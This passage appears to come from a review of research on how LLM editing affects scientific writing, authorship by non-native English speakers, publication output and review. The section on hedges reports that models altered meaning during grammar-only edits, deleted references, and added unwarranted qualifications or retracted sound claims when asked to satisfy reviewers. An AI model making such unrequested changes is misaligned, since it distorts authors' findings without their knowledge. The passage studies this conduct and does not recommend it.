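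None of these studies observed authors using an LLM. Hubarava and Ineichen point to machine translation, editorial practices and stylistic fashion as other possible causes. But LLMs are the most likely main cause of the sudden shift towards longer words, since they make the same change when researchers have them rewrite human text.

### How expert readers judged rewritten passages

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, combined a study of real papers with a rewriting experiment and then asked readers for their opinion. They collected 37,760 full papers in computational linguistics, 20,259 from 2020 to 2022 and the rest from July 2023 to December 2024. They also took one passage, usually from the introduction, from each of 3,000 papers published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, improve it. Colleagues and students supplied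 prompts they had used on their own writing, such as "Please polish the following text".

About 13% of the words found in both periods became significantly more or less frequent. Some changes reflect new research topics, as when "embedding" declined and "prompt" rose. Others are stylistic. Authors wrote "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" more often, and "use", "good" and "then" less. Many of the general words whose frequency changed most in real papers were also among those GPT-3.5 added or removed most in the 3,000 passages. The subject of those passages stayed the same, so a change of topic cannot explain the overlap.

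A few words also changed meaning. In the earlier papers, "utilize" often meant using something to its full potential. In the later ones it more often just means "use", so the distinction some authors made between the two words is fading.

Miletić and Falk then looked for differences in grammar and style. They associate LLM use with longer words, a less varied vocabulary, and more negations and adverbial clauses (clauses that begin with words such as "while" or "because"). Human writers used more brackets and conjunctions. GPT-3.5 also changed the content, often deleting references from the passages it was supposed to improve.

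These features distinguished GPT-3.5's rewrites from the originals much better than they distinguished later papers from earlier ones. In a statistical model, they accounted for 29% of the variation in the first comparison and 5.6% in the second. We would expect such a gap, because many paragraphs in the later papers were probably written and edited without an LLM.

In the reading study, 20 researchers in the field each compared 20 pairs of passages without being told which was the original and which was the GPT-3.5 rewrite. Two researchers judged each of the 200 pairs. On a scale from −2 to 2, where zero means no preference, they favoured the rewrites by 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity. The preference of 0.08 for trustworthiness was too small to rule out chance.

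Experts found the rewrites clearer even though LLMs tend to use longer words when rewriting, which lowers Flesch readability scores. One likely reason is that specialists read "utilize" as quickly as "use" and benefit more from smoother sentences. Readers outside the field, or still learning English, might not find the rewrites clearer.

Miletić and Falk later interviewed five of the 20 panel members. The five were generally negative about LLM writing, and most had guessed, without much certainty, which passages were the model's. Their views seem inconsistent with the panel's favourable ratings, but these five may have been less enthusiastic than the rest.

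The panel was small and came from one field. Miletić and Falk chose the pairs by hand and removed any with obvious LLM artefacts, which probably improved the rewrites' ratings. Some prompts had asked for better readability. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the ratings are weak evidence of how readers would respond to the models that authors use now. The study also didn't test whether readers understood the rewrites any better.

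### Hedges and changes of meaning

A hedge is a word such as "may", "suggest" or "likely" that limits how firmly an author commits to a claim. In a scientific paper, the hedge is part of the finding, so an editor who removes it to strengthen a sentence changes the finding.

Hedges have become rarer in some fields. *SciZoom* (2026) found that they fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after ChatGPT's release, from roughly one in every 530 words to one in every 690. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" were as common as before. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* found that abstracts with signs of LLM influence hedged less and used the passive voice less than others. Hubarava and Ineichen found that hedging declined in all three of their arXiv groups but increased on medRxiv. Word counts cannot show whether the missing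 hedges were needed.

Exaggeration is just as hard to measure by counting words. Cunningham and colleagues found about 30% more "hype" terms in abstracts with many AI-associated words than in those with few. Their list includes "comprehensive" and "robust", which LLMs often add as decoration, so some of the increase may reflect a change in vocabulary more than bolder claims about results.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested how LLM edits change a text, using 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three LLMs, with instructions ranging from a general revision to grammar corrections only. Even the grammar edits altered the content.

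One student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was supposed to correct only the grammar, but it dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion. A tired author could easily miss this kind of error in a fluent paragraph.

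Abdulhai and colleagues tested small, cheap models on student opinion essays rather than scientific papers. The expert comments may also have led the models to change more than grammar. The researchers measured changes in meaning mainly with embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that software can compare it with others. Embeddings also reflect wording, so part of the measured shift may be a change in style.

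*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on scientific text by having 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. An LLM then checked each rewrite for qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported. When told only to polish the paragraph, none of the models added more unsupported qualifications than the human authors had written. In a related test of six models, however, polishing softened between 3% and 11% of the original claims.

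The models behaved very differently when instructed to make the paragraph hold up under peer review. The table compares six of the 12 models with the original authors. Its first column of figures covers paragraphs that analyse results, and the other two cover all paragraphs.

| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
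| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

Recent OpenAI models thus tend to add caution, the opposite of what the machine-learning abstracts had suggested. The effect was strongest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns, but asking for scientific accuracy also produced much of the effect. In another test, each model reviewed the paragraph and then revised it to address its own criticism. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted 11% to 25% of the original claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted about 1%.

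Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers and agreed that 28 of the 48 changed claims they examined had needed changing, often because the original was overstated, and that ten had not. They also checked 60 added qualifications, most of them by GPT-6 Astra, and agreed that only 16 were warranted, while 36 were redundant and three were wrong.

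Four other doctoral students read rewrites by GPT-6 Astra, some only polished and others revised to satisfy reviewers. They rated the polished rewrites 5.75 out of 7 for ease of reading and the revised ones 5.05. They also thought the findings were stated less confidently in the revised ones. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both kinds, but four readers are too few to generalise from.

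The risk to an author now depends on the model and what it is asked to do. Asking only for polishing is safest in these tests, although the essay experiment shows that even a grammar correction needs checking against the original. A model asked to satisfy reviewers may add so many disclaimers that they obscure a sound result.

### Uniformity of style

Millions of authors now get help from the same few models, which might make their papers sound alike. Stock phrases are the most obvious sign. "Existing methods often" became about six times as common in machine-learning abstracts after ChatGPT's release. *SciZoom* counted 10.3 times as many uses as before, in a collection 1.68 times as large. "Recent advancements in" increased almost as much.

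Experiments support the idea that LLMs narrow the range of styles. In the essay study, three models from different companies all moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions went in many different directions. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that texts polished or rephrased by LLMs became more alike in style but kept their meaning. It also found that texts on online platforms varied less in linguistic complexity after ChatGPT's release.

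In ophthalmology, Neubauer and colleagues found that abstracts used a wider range of words after October 2023, whereas Miletić and Falk had found a narrower range in computational linguistics. Flesch scores in ophthalmology also became more spread out. LLM users could still be writing more like one another. If half the authors in a field adopt a new style and the other half keep their old ones, the field becomes more varied for a while. If that explanation is right, the spread should shrink again once nearly everyone uses an LLM.

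Scientific English had also begun to lose some of its variety before ChatGPT. People who write in a second language often leave traces of their first, such as a habitual word order or a favourite connective. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained software to identify authors' native languages from these traces in their papers. The software's score fell by 10 to 12 percentage points between the period before neural networks and the LLM era. Most of the drop coincided with the arrival of neural machine translation, and the further decline after LLMs appeared was not statistically significant. Papers by native speakers of Chinese were an exception, as they stayed as easy to identify as before or became easier.

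## What authors who are not native English speakers have gained

Scientists who learned English as a second language had the most to gain from software that writes it well. The English in their papers has probably improved, and they seem to publish somewhat more, but there is little sign so far that reviewers treat them more equally, except for authors in China.

### The cost of English before ChatGPT

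In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists between June and October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The respondents were Bangladeshi, Bolivian, British, Japanese, Nepali, Nigerian, Spanish or Ukrainian, and all had published at least one paper in English as first author. They reported how long it took them to read the last paper they read and to draft the last one they wrote. The table covers respondents with only one English-language paper and separates countries with moderate English proficiency (Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine) from those with low proficiency (Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal).

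| | Native English speakers | Moderate-proficiency countries | Low-proficiency countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a first draft | – | 51% | 30% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |

Reading in English could take non-native speakers up to 19 extra working days a year. They estimated that the same tasks would take them less time in their first language than they took native English speakers, so the delay does seem to come from English. About 43% of the non-native speakers said that journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3% of native speakers. Japanese researchers tended to pay for professional editing, while those from Bangladesh and Nepal mostly did not, presumably because they couldn't afford it. A free LLM would therefore save researchers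 from Bangladesh and Nepal less money than it would save Japanese researchers, but it would give them help they had been doing without.

All these figures depend on what researchers remembered and how they explained their own rejections. An editor who turns down a weak paper may also complain about its English, and the author may remember the complaint. On the other hand, the survey missed anyone who had given up before publishing in English. Amano and colleagues suspect that such dropouts also explain why more experienced authors no longer needed extra time to write.

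The later studies measured published text and reviews, not hours of work, so they cannot show how much of this time LLMs have saved. Some of the burden also falls outside writing. About 30% of early-career researchers from Japan and Spain often or always avoided conferences held in English because of the language.

### Who adopted AI writing fastest

In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) used mixture estimation to measure the share of AI-generated sentences in the introductions and discussions of 2.06 million biomedical papers accepted between 2021 and 2024. The estimated share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The starting figures are mostly error, because they predate ChatGPT. The increase was about four percentage points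 larger in papers from non-English-speaking countries, or about two points larger when they compared papers within the same journals and subfields and adjusted for features such as length and number of authors.

The two-point gap is small, but the grouping was crude. A country counted as English-speaking if at least 20% of its people spoke English, and authors were classified by where they worked, so a Korean scientist in Boston was in the English-speaking group. Individual countries differed much more. The average share rose by 3.5 points in papers from the Netherlands, which ranks first for English as a second language, and by 10.2 points in papers from China, which ranks 91st. Across all countries, the rise tended to be larger where English proficiency was lower.

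Career stage mattered too, though mainly for corresponding authors, who usually oversee a project. Papers whose corresponding author had been publishing for less than 15 years showed larger increases than those by senior colleagues, as did papers by less cited authors and by those outside the top 100 institutions. Among first authors in non-English-speaking countries, who usually write the draft, the gap between junior and senior researchers was only 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. For whoever writes the draft, then, working in a non-English-speaking country seems to matter more than seniority.

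Biomedical researchers who had published on AI before 2023 also increased their use more than others did, by about one extra point, and the difference was larger outside English-speaking countries. The researchers who most need help with English may not know how to get it from a model, or may not be able to afford the best models. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also reports a higher share of first authors from outside the English-speaking world among LLM-assisted papers, but warns that unequal access to advanced tools could create new advantages.

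### Fluency and the pull towards American English

Using Grammarly, Xu and colleagues found that authors outside English-speaking countries made slightly fewer language errors in their preprints within months of ChatGPT's release. But LLMs might be steering everyone towards the same style of fluent English, when many are possible.

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) examined 5.65 million papers from 2021 to 2024 that had at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. It used embeddings to measure how closely each title and abstract resembled those of papers from the same field and year whose authors all worked in the United States. It counted a paper as AI-assisted if the title or abstract contained a word associated with LLMs whose frequency in the paper's field had at least quadrupled since 2021.

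AI-assisted papers moved closer to American writing than other papers in the same journal and year, by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. The average similarity score was already 0.82 out of 1, and the 2024 shift was little more than a tenth of the scores' standard deviation. The shift was larger for teams from a single country than for international ones, and larger still where the national language is very different from English. We would expect this pattern if LLMs were replacing help that English-speaking co-authors used to give.

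The direction of the shift is more convincing than its size. The shift remained when Filimonovic and colleagues used American papers from 2021 as the baseline for every comparison, so it does not depend on Americans' own use of LLMs. But embeddings reflect a paper's subject as well as its style, and one fashionable word is weak evidence that an author used a model. When the researchers required at least two such words, the shift disappeared in 2023 and was smaller in 2024.

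*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* tested how well software could identify authors' first languages from their abstracts. Japanese became much harder to recognise. One classifier's score for it, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.76 for abstracts published up to 2015 to 0.46 for those from 2023 to 2025. Native speakers may also be losing a national style, as another classifier's score for British English fell from 0.57 to 0.24, and the software labelled most of the British abstracts it missed as American.

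The same study had GPT-4o rewrite the oldest abstracts. One classifier's overall score fell from 0.73 to 0.46, a larger drop than a decade of real change had produced. It recognised 56% of the British abstracts before the rewriting and 11% afterwards. Real authors rarely have AI rewrite every sentence, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to a description of current papers. The figures for real papers are also uncertain, because each language had only 50 abstracts per period and the researchers inferred native language from names and workplaces.

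### Whether weak English gets weaker help

A model might respond less well to an author whose instructions are in poor English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested this in *Lost in Translation*, using requests that real users had typed in Chinese. An LLM translated each request into English several times, at levels from very poor to excellent on five aspects of writing: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. Then 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered a sample of 5,000 requests, and another LLM rated the answers.

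The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but the answers did tend to have the same deeper weaknesses as the requests, such as poor organisation and a narrow vocabulary. A one-level improvement in one aspect of a request, on the four-level scale, was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

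This probably matters little to a scientist who asks a model to correct a finished draft. A prompt's content and vocabulary mattered less for editing than for other tasks, and its grammar and spelling mattered little for translation. Authors can also write the prompt in their own language, borrow a colleague's or ask again. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the first answers to simulated requests for general writing tasks, and their LLM judge agreed only moderately with human raters.

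The risk is greater when an author gives a model rough notes and asks for a section. If the model follows the order and emphasis of the notes, the result may be grammatical but badly argued. Authors who struggle with English may find this harder to notice because the sentences look correct.

### More papers, longer papers and fewer co-authors

Liu and colleagues found that biomedical authors whose AI use grew most tended to publish slightly more than before, especially outside English-speaking countries. In preprints, Kusumegi and colleagues found larger output gains among authors with Asian names. Neither result proves that LLMs caused the extra papers, since researchers with a lot to publish have more reason to use them.

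Papers have also grown longer. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, counted the words in all 109,393 research articles that the multidisciplinary journal *PLOS ONE* published between 2019 and late 2025. In 2019, articles with a first author in an English-speaking country were on average 728 words longer than the rest. By 2025 the gap had shrunk by 39%, to 443 words. Articles from Africa grew most after 2022, by 14.8%. Some of the additional text may describe methods more fully, and some may be padding that takes an author no effort to produce, but a word count can't distinguish between them.

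Among articles whose first author worked outside English-speaking countries, the average number of authors fell from 6.54 in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025, while teams led from English-speaking countries stayed the same size. The share of articles in the first group with a co-author in an English-speaking country fell from 17.8% in 2019 to 12.2% in 2025. Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that LLMs may now do language work that co-authors once did. Political tension between China and the United States may also have contributed, though collaboration fell in every region they examined. The pandemic had already reduced collaboration in 2020 and 2021, before a partial recovery.

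A scientist loses little by working without a co-author who was there only to fix the English. But people who rewrite a paragraph also question it, and a co-author abroad may offer contacts, equipment or a job. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025), one computer scientist said that senior students and a supervisor used to help rewrite papers, but now gave only high-level comments and left the wording to the author.

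### Acceptance

Lepp and Smith studied whether ChatGPT had changed how reviewers treat authors who are not native English speakers, using 76,453 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2024. Papers received lower ratings and more criticism of their clarity when more of their authors worked in countries whose students normally need an English test to enter an American university. This was true even after adjusting for reviewers' comments on accuracy, novelty and other scientific qualities.

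After ChatGPT's release the gaps narrowed a little, but most of the changes were too small to rule out chance. The exception was China, whose authors no longer received lower ratings than others. The data cannot show why, and they end too early for a firm conclusion, since authors submitting to the 2024 conference had had ChatGPT for less than a year. Some of the original gap may reflect differences in the research that the adjustment missed.

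Lepp and Smith also interviewed 14 people involved in the conference, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. Some reviewers had previously taken missing plurals and clumsy sentences as signs of a foreign author, and sometimes of weak research. Now that LLMs were removing those errors, these reviewers looked for words such as "delve" and a flowery style instead. One said typical ChatGPT writing made her trust a paper less, then realised she had said the same about grammatical mistakes. "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" she added. Interviews with 14 volunteers cannot show how common this is, but they suggest why better grammar might not bring better ratings.

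AI use brought no benefit in review at *Organization Science* either. LLM reviewers may have different biases from human ones. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers, and in confident and cautious versions. Six LLMs then reviewed the papers. Native style made only a small difference, which varied between models, while confident wording consistently earned better reviews. The non-native versions contained no grammatical errors, so the experiment did not test how these LLMs treat broken English. But the results suggest that authors who have been marked down for weak English could also be marked down for honest hedging.

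### An unfair barrier or a new standard

In the open letter *The Human Guarantee* (2026), early-career geoscientists argue for AI assistance and ask institutions to provide fair access to the tools and training in using them. A good measurement is just as good when the person reporting it is unsure of their English. Wealthy laboratories could always pay for editing, and LLMs give similar help to laboratories that could not. The geoscientists also expect authors to check that edits preserve their meaning, which is harder for those who read English slowly.

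Critics doubt that making everyone sound alike is fair. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), a dialogue among language scholars, one contributor observes that chatbots' advice follows the conventions of English-speaking academia. Another replaces "delve" and "underscore" so that reviewers will not think an AI wrote the text. In Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), Lepp said that relying on LLMs puts the burden of change on authors and leaves reviewers' biases in place.

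The objection about style seems weaker than the one about suspicion. Journals demanded conventional English long before ChatGPT, and authors who could not write it paid for editing or risked rejection. LLMs have mostly made that demand cheaper to meet, and the measured shift towards American English is slight. But if reviewers distrust text that sounds like ChatGPT, they penalise authors for using help that was meant to put them on equal terms with native speakers, much as early AI detectors did. That distrust may fade as native speakers use LLMs more, because the style will then reveal less about where an author comes from. Filimonovic and colleagues recommend that journals tell reviewers to treat declared language help as irrelevant to a paper's scientific merit.

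Other inequalities would remain even if reviewers were fair. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that AI makes language and drafting easier but favours research with plentiful data and computing power. Scientists in poorer countries who study local problems often lack both.

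## More papers per author, and polished writing as a weaker sign of quality

Researchers who save time on writing can put it into better experiments or into more papers. Several studies find that LLM users now post or publish more than similar colleagues, although the size of the difference is disputed. Polished prose, which editors long treated as a rough sign of careful work, has also become a poorer guide to a paper's quality.

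### Output after a first AI-assisted paper

Kusumegi and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN (working papers in the social sciences, law and humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv. They excluded arXiv papers in the core AI fields from the output comparison because the boom in AI research could have been mistaken for an effect of LLMs.

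To find LLM users, the researchers applied mixture estimation to individual abstracts, with GPT-3.5 rewrites as the sample of LLM text. They counted an abstract posted after December 2022 as AI-assisted if the estimated share of LLM text was above 10%. An author became an "adopter" in the month of their first AI-assisted paper, and the researchers assumed that adopters kept using LLMs.

Kusumegi and colleagues counted monthly preprints from January 2022 for 168,553 authors who had each posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021. They compared adopters with authors whose papers the detector never flagged, and assigned each of the unflagged authors a random adoption date. If adopters went from two papers a year to three, a factor of 1.5, while the others went from two to 2.2, a factor of 1.1, the estimated gain would be 36%, because 1.5 is 36% more than 1.1. The overall estimates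 exclude the month of adoption, because every adopter posts at least one paper in that month.

| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average papers per author in 2022 | 2.38 | 1.65 | 1.83 |
| Gain in output after adoption | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Gain for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Gain for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |
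| Gain when an abstract counts as AI-assisted only above 50% | 20.1% | 15.8% | 42.5% |

The percentages look large partly because most authors post few papers. In a simpler calculation, the gain was 0.83 papers per author per year on arXiv, 0.66 on bioRxiv and 0.55 on SSRN.

The range from 23.7% to 89.3% fits the idea that LLMs help most where English is the greatest obstacle. But software guessed ethnicity from names, and many people with Asian names grew up speaking English. The article is also inconsistent about the number for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions on arXiv. The main text gives 43.0%, but the supplementary figure shows 37.7%, which matches the table, and 43.0% for everyone with an East Asian name.

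### The dispute over when adoption began

The detector can flag an author only in a month when they post a paper, and a month with three papers gives it three chances. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this can make output appear to rise when it hasn't.

Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, at a constant pace, and a detector flags one paper in five at random. The month before the first flag cannot contain a flagged paper. Quiet months are more likely to meet that condition than busy ones, so that month averages only 0.8 papers (if output varies in the usual random way). After the first flag the condition no longer applies, and the average returns to one. Output seems to have risen by 25%, although the author's pace has not changed. If the detector flags a share p of papers, the apparent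 output after adoption is 1/(1 − p) times the output before it. Leaving out the month of the first flag does not remove the distortion, which comes from the month before.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose average output never changed. When they dated each author's adoption of AI by the first flagged paper, a standard statistical test found a rise in output in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% when they assigned dates at random.

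They then rebuilt the study with real arXiv papers and found a gain of about 43%, close to the published result. Next they replaced the LLM detector with flags unrelated to AI. Flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" produced a gain of about 45%, and flagging papers at random produced a gain of about 35%. The LLM detector produced a gain of about 12% when they ran it on papers from before ChatGPT.

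In August, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the problem was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. They randomly flagged 14.7% of papers, the same share that their detector had flagged. After the first flag, output was about 13% higher with the real detector than with the random flags.

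Two of their other tests avoid the problem. In the first, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared those authors' output in the first half of 2022 with the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17.3%, while the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. This test has no control group, so the increase would include any general growth in output over those two years. In the second, they compared new adopters with a group that included authors who would adopt later, so that the distortion affected both groups. The gain was about 7%, which they consider a lower bound because some of the comparison group soon began using LLMs too.

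The two groups of researchers also disagree about why the gain shrinks under a stricter definition of AI-assisted text (last row of the table). Kusumegi and colleagues think a strict test counts light users as non-adopters, which hides part of the effect. Renault and colleagues point out that a strict test flags fewer papers, which makes the artificial rise smaller. The detector's lead over random flags grew to about 20% under the strict definition, which favours a real association.

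The association therefore probably still holds, but 7% to 25% is a more believable range for those years than 36% to 60%. Kusumegi and colleagues now say that their claim concerns the existence and direction of the association, not its exact size. They also do not claim that LLMs caused it, since productive authors may be more likely to use LLMs.

### Output with newer models

A rise in preprints might consist of papers that no journal would accept. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) instead counted peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences. The data in their latest version, from October 2026, runs to the end of 2025. They counted 12 words whose use had at least tripled since 2021 and classified researchers as AI-assisted writers if those words became more common in their titles and abstracts after 2022.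 They paired 53,709 of these researchers with others who had similar publication records, careers and fields.

AI-assisted writers published 19% more than matched researchers in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The average researcher in the sample had published 0.64 papers in 2022, so the 2025 increase amounts to about half an extra paper a year. Gains were larger for early-career researchers and for those in countries whose languages are very different from English. AI-assisted writers also worked with more co-authors in 2025 and published 36% more single-author papers.

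This design has no adoption month, so it avoids the error that Renault and colleagues identified, but it may have a related one. A researcher who had never used any of the 12 words before 2023 counts as AI-assisted if one of them appears in a later title or abstract, and every additional paper is another chance for that to happen. Publishing more could therefore make a researcher more likely to be classified as AI-assisted, in addition to any effect of AI on how much they publish. The 72% estimate may be much too high, even though it stayed above 50% when Filimonovic and colleagues varied their definitions. It is also far above the slight increase that Liu and colleagues found in biomedicine.

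Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, used arXiv's submission counts and author lists rather than an AI detector. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, close to their long-run rate. They rose well above that trend only after agentic models were released in late 2025. These models can carry out long tasks, such as writing code, running an analysis and drafting the results, with little supervision.

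The lack of an earlier rise also suggests that the first estimates were too high. If a third of authors had increased their output by 36%, the total would have grown by about 12%, which should have been visible. A 15% increase by a fifth of authors would have raised the total by only 3%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

Mathematics changed most, and its number of papers more than doubled between September 2025 and September 2026. Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth to more authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. The average author appeared on 1.27 papers in September 2026, up from 1.11 a year before. The number of people who appeared on more than five papers in the month rose from three to 53. Much of that rise reflects the larger number of papers, since in samples of equal size the count rose only from three to eight.

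More authors are also working alone. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, single-author papers increased by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology, they increased by 44% even though the total number of papers fell. In experimental particle physics, where large teams run the experiments, the share of single-author papers did not rise. One would expect this pattern if the new models can do much of the work in research that can be done at a desk.

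Contaldi's paper is an example. Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 interventions from Contaldi, who estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. The submission counts do not identify which other papers were produced this way or measure their quality. An unrelated change in the more theoretical fields could have produced the same pattern, though Contaldi knows of no such change.

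### Different reading

LLM users also seem to cite different work. Kusumegi and colleagues compared reference lists before and after researchers adopted LLMs and found that adopters cited 11.9% more books, though the increase was not statistically significant on SSRN. The works they cited were also 0.379 years newer. The citation impact of these works was 2.34% lower, partly because newer work has had less time to collect citations.

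In a separate analysis, Kusumegi and colleagues studied what people read, using records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers. They compared visitors from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with visitors from Google before and after Microsoft added an LLM to Bing in February 2023. After the change, Bing users opened 26.3% more books than expected without it, and the papers they opened were about two months newer. Many of them were probably still using ordinary search, so the effect of the LLM itself could be larger.

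Kusumegi and colleagues think this shows researchers reading more broadly, and it is evidence against the fear that LLMs would lead everyone to the same famous papers. But a little-known reference may be a good paper that others overlooked or a poor fit for the sentence that cites it, and the data do not show which. *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), adds that Kusumegi's team counted only references it could confirm as real.

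### How cheap polish loses its value

A hypothetical editor has 100 manuscripts, 50 strong and 50 weak. Before LLMs, 40 of the strong manuscripts and 10 of the weak ones are well written. A well-written manuscript then has an 80% chance of being strong (40 in 50), while a badly written one has a 20% chance, so the editor can learn a good deal about a manuscript's quality from its first page.

Now every author has an LLM, and all 100 manuscripts are well written. Good writing no longer helps the editor tell strong manuscripts from weak ones, and the chance that a well-written manuscript is strong falls to 50%. If easier writing also brings in 50 more weak manuscripts, that chance falls to one in three. The research in the original 100 is no worse, but the editor has to read much more of each manuscript to judge it.

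Polished writing has also become a weaker sign of quality on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for paid work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the arrival of an AI tool there that writes cover letters. The link between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied weakened by 52%, and employers gave more weight to applicants' work histories. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

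The weaker link between polished writing and quality should harm journals less than employers who decide from a short cover letter, because editors see the whole paper and send promising ones to experts. It matters most when an editor first reads a paper.

### The reversal in scientific papers

Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether something similar had happened to scientific prose. They scored each abstract for complexity with the reversed Flesch formula. They measured quality by whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by mid-2024.

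Among papers that the detector did not flag, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published. This agrees with earlier research, in which scientists tended to give higher ratings to work with more complex writing. AI-assisted abstracts were more complex on average, but their papers were less likely to be published, and that likelihood fell as the abstracts became more complex. The pattern appeared on all three preprint servers.

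The reversal is consistent but fairly small. In the study's regressions for arXiv, an abstract 20 points more complex had roughly 8% higher odds of publication if the detector had not flagged it and roughly 16% lower odds if it had. Part of this difference arose because AI-assisted papers tended to be newer, which gave them less time to get through review, or came from different fields. Among papers from the same month and field, the odds were only about 4% higher for unflagged abstracts and 4% lower for flagged ones.

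AI-assisted papers were also less likely to be published than other papers with equally complex writing. When abstracts had a Flesch score of zero, meaning they were very hard to read, the odds of publication within the same month and field were about 21% lower for AI-assisted preprints on arXiv, 18% lower on SSRN and 8% lower on bioRxiv.

The researchers repeated the test on 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, which had about 28,000 public reviews. The data include rejected papers and each reviewer's rating, so they do not depend on how long a journal takes. The researchers found the same reversal, but the differences were too small for an editor to use in judging an individual manuscript. An extra 20 points of complexity were associated with a rating only about 0.1 points higher for unflagged papers and 0.06 points lower for AI-assisted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10.

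The reversal seems to depend more on vocabulary than on sentence structure. It also appeared when Kusumegi and colleagues counted syllables per word or promotional words, but it was much weaker when they measured sentence length. Promotional words made up 1.64% of the text in AI-assisted arXiv abstracts and 0.97% in the others.

### What might explain the reversal

If LLMs made every paper sound equally good, complexity would be unrelated to quality, so a reversal needs another explanation. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. This could happen if authors with little to report rely on the model most heavily. For example, if 20 strong and 20 weak papers are AI-assisted, and the model has written elaborate prose for five of the strong ones and 15 of the weak ones, an elaborate paper has a 25% chance of being strong and a plain one has a 75%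 chance.

The same result could occur even if the research were equally good. If many reviewers distrust typical ChatGPT phrasing, as some told Lepp and Smith they did, a sound paper in elaborate LLM prose will get lower ratings and be harder to publish. Publication and review scores both depend on reviewers, so a rejection or a low score could reflect either weak research or a style reviewers dislike.

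The detector may add to the effect. It can misclassify a paper as human-written if the author used an LLM and then carefully edited the output. If authors who edit carefully are also careful researchers, the AI-assisted group loses some of its best papers.

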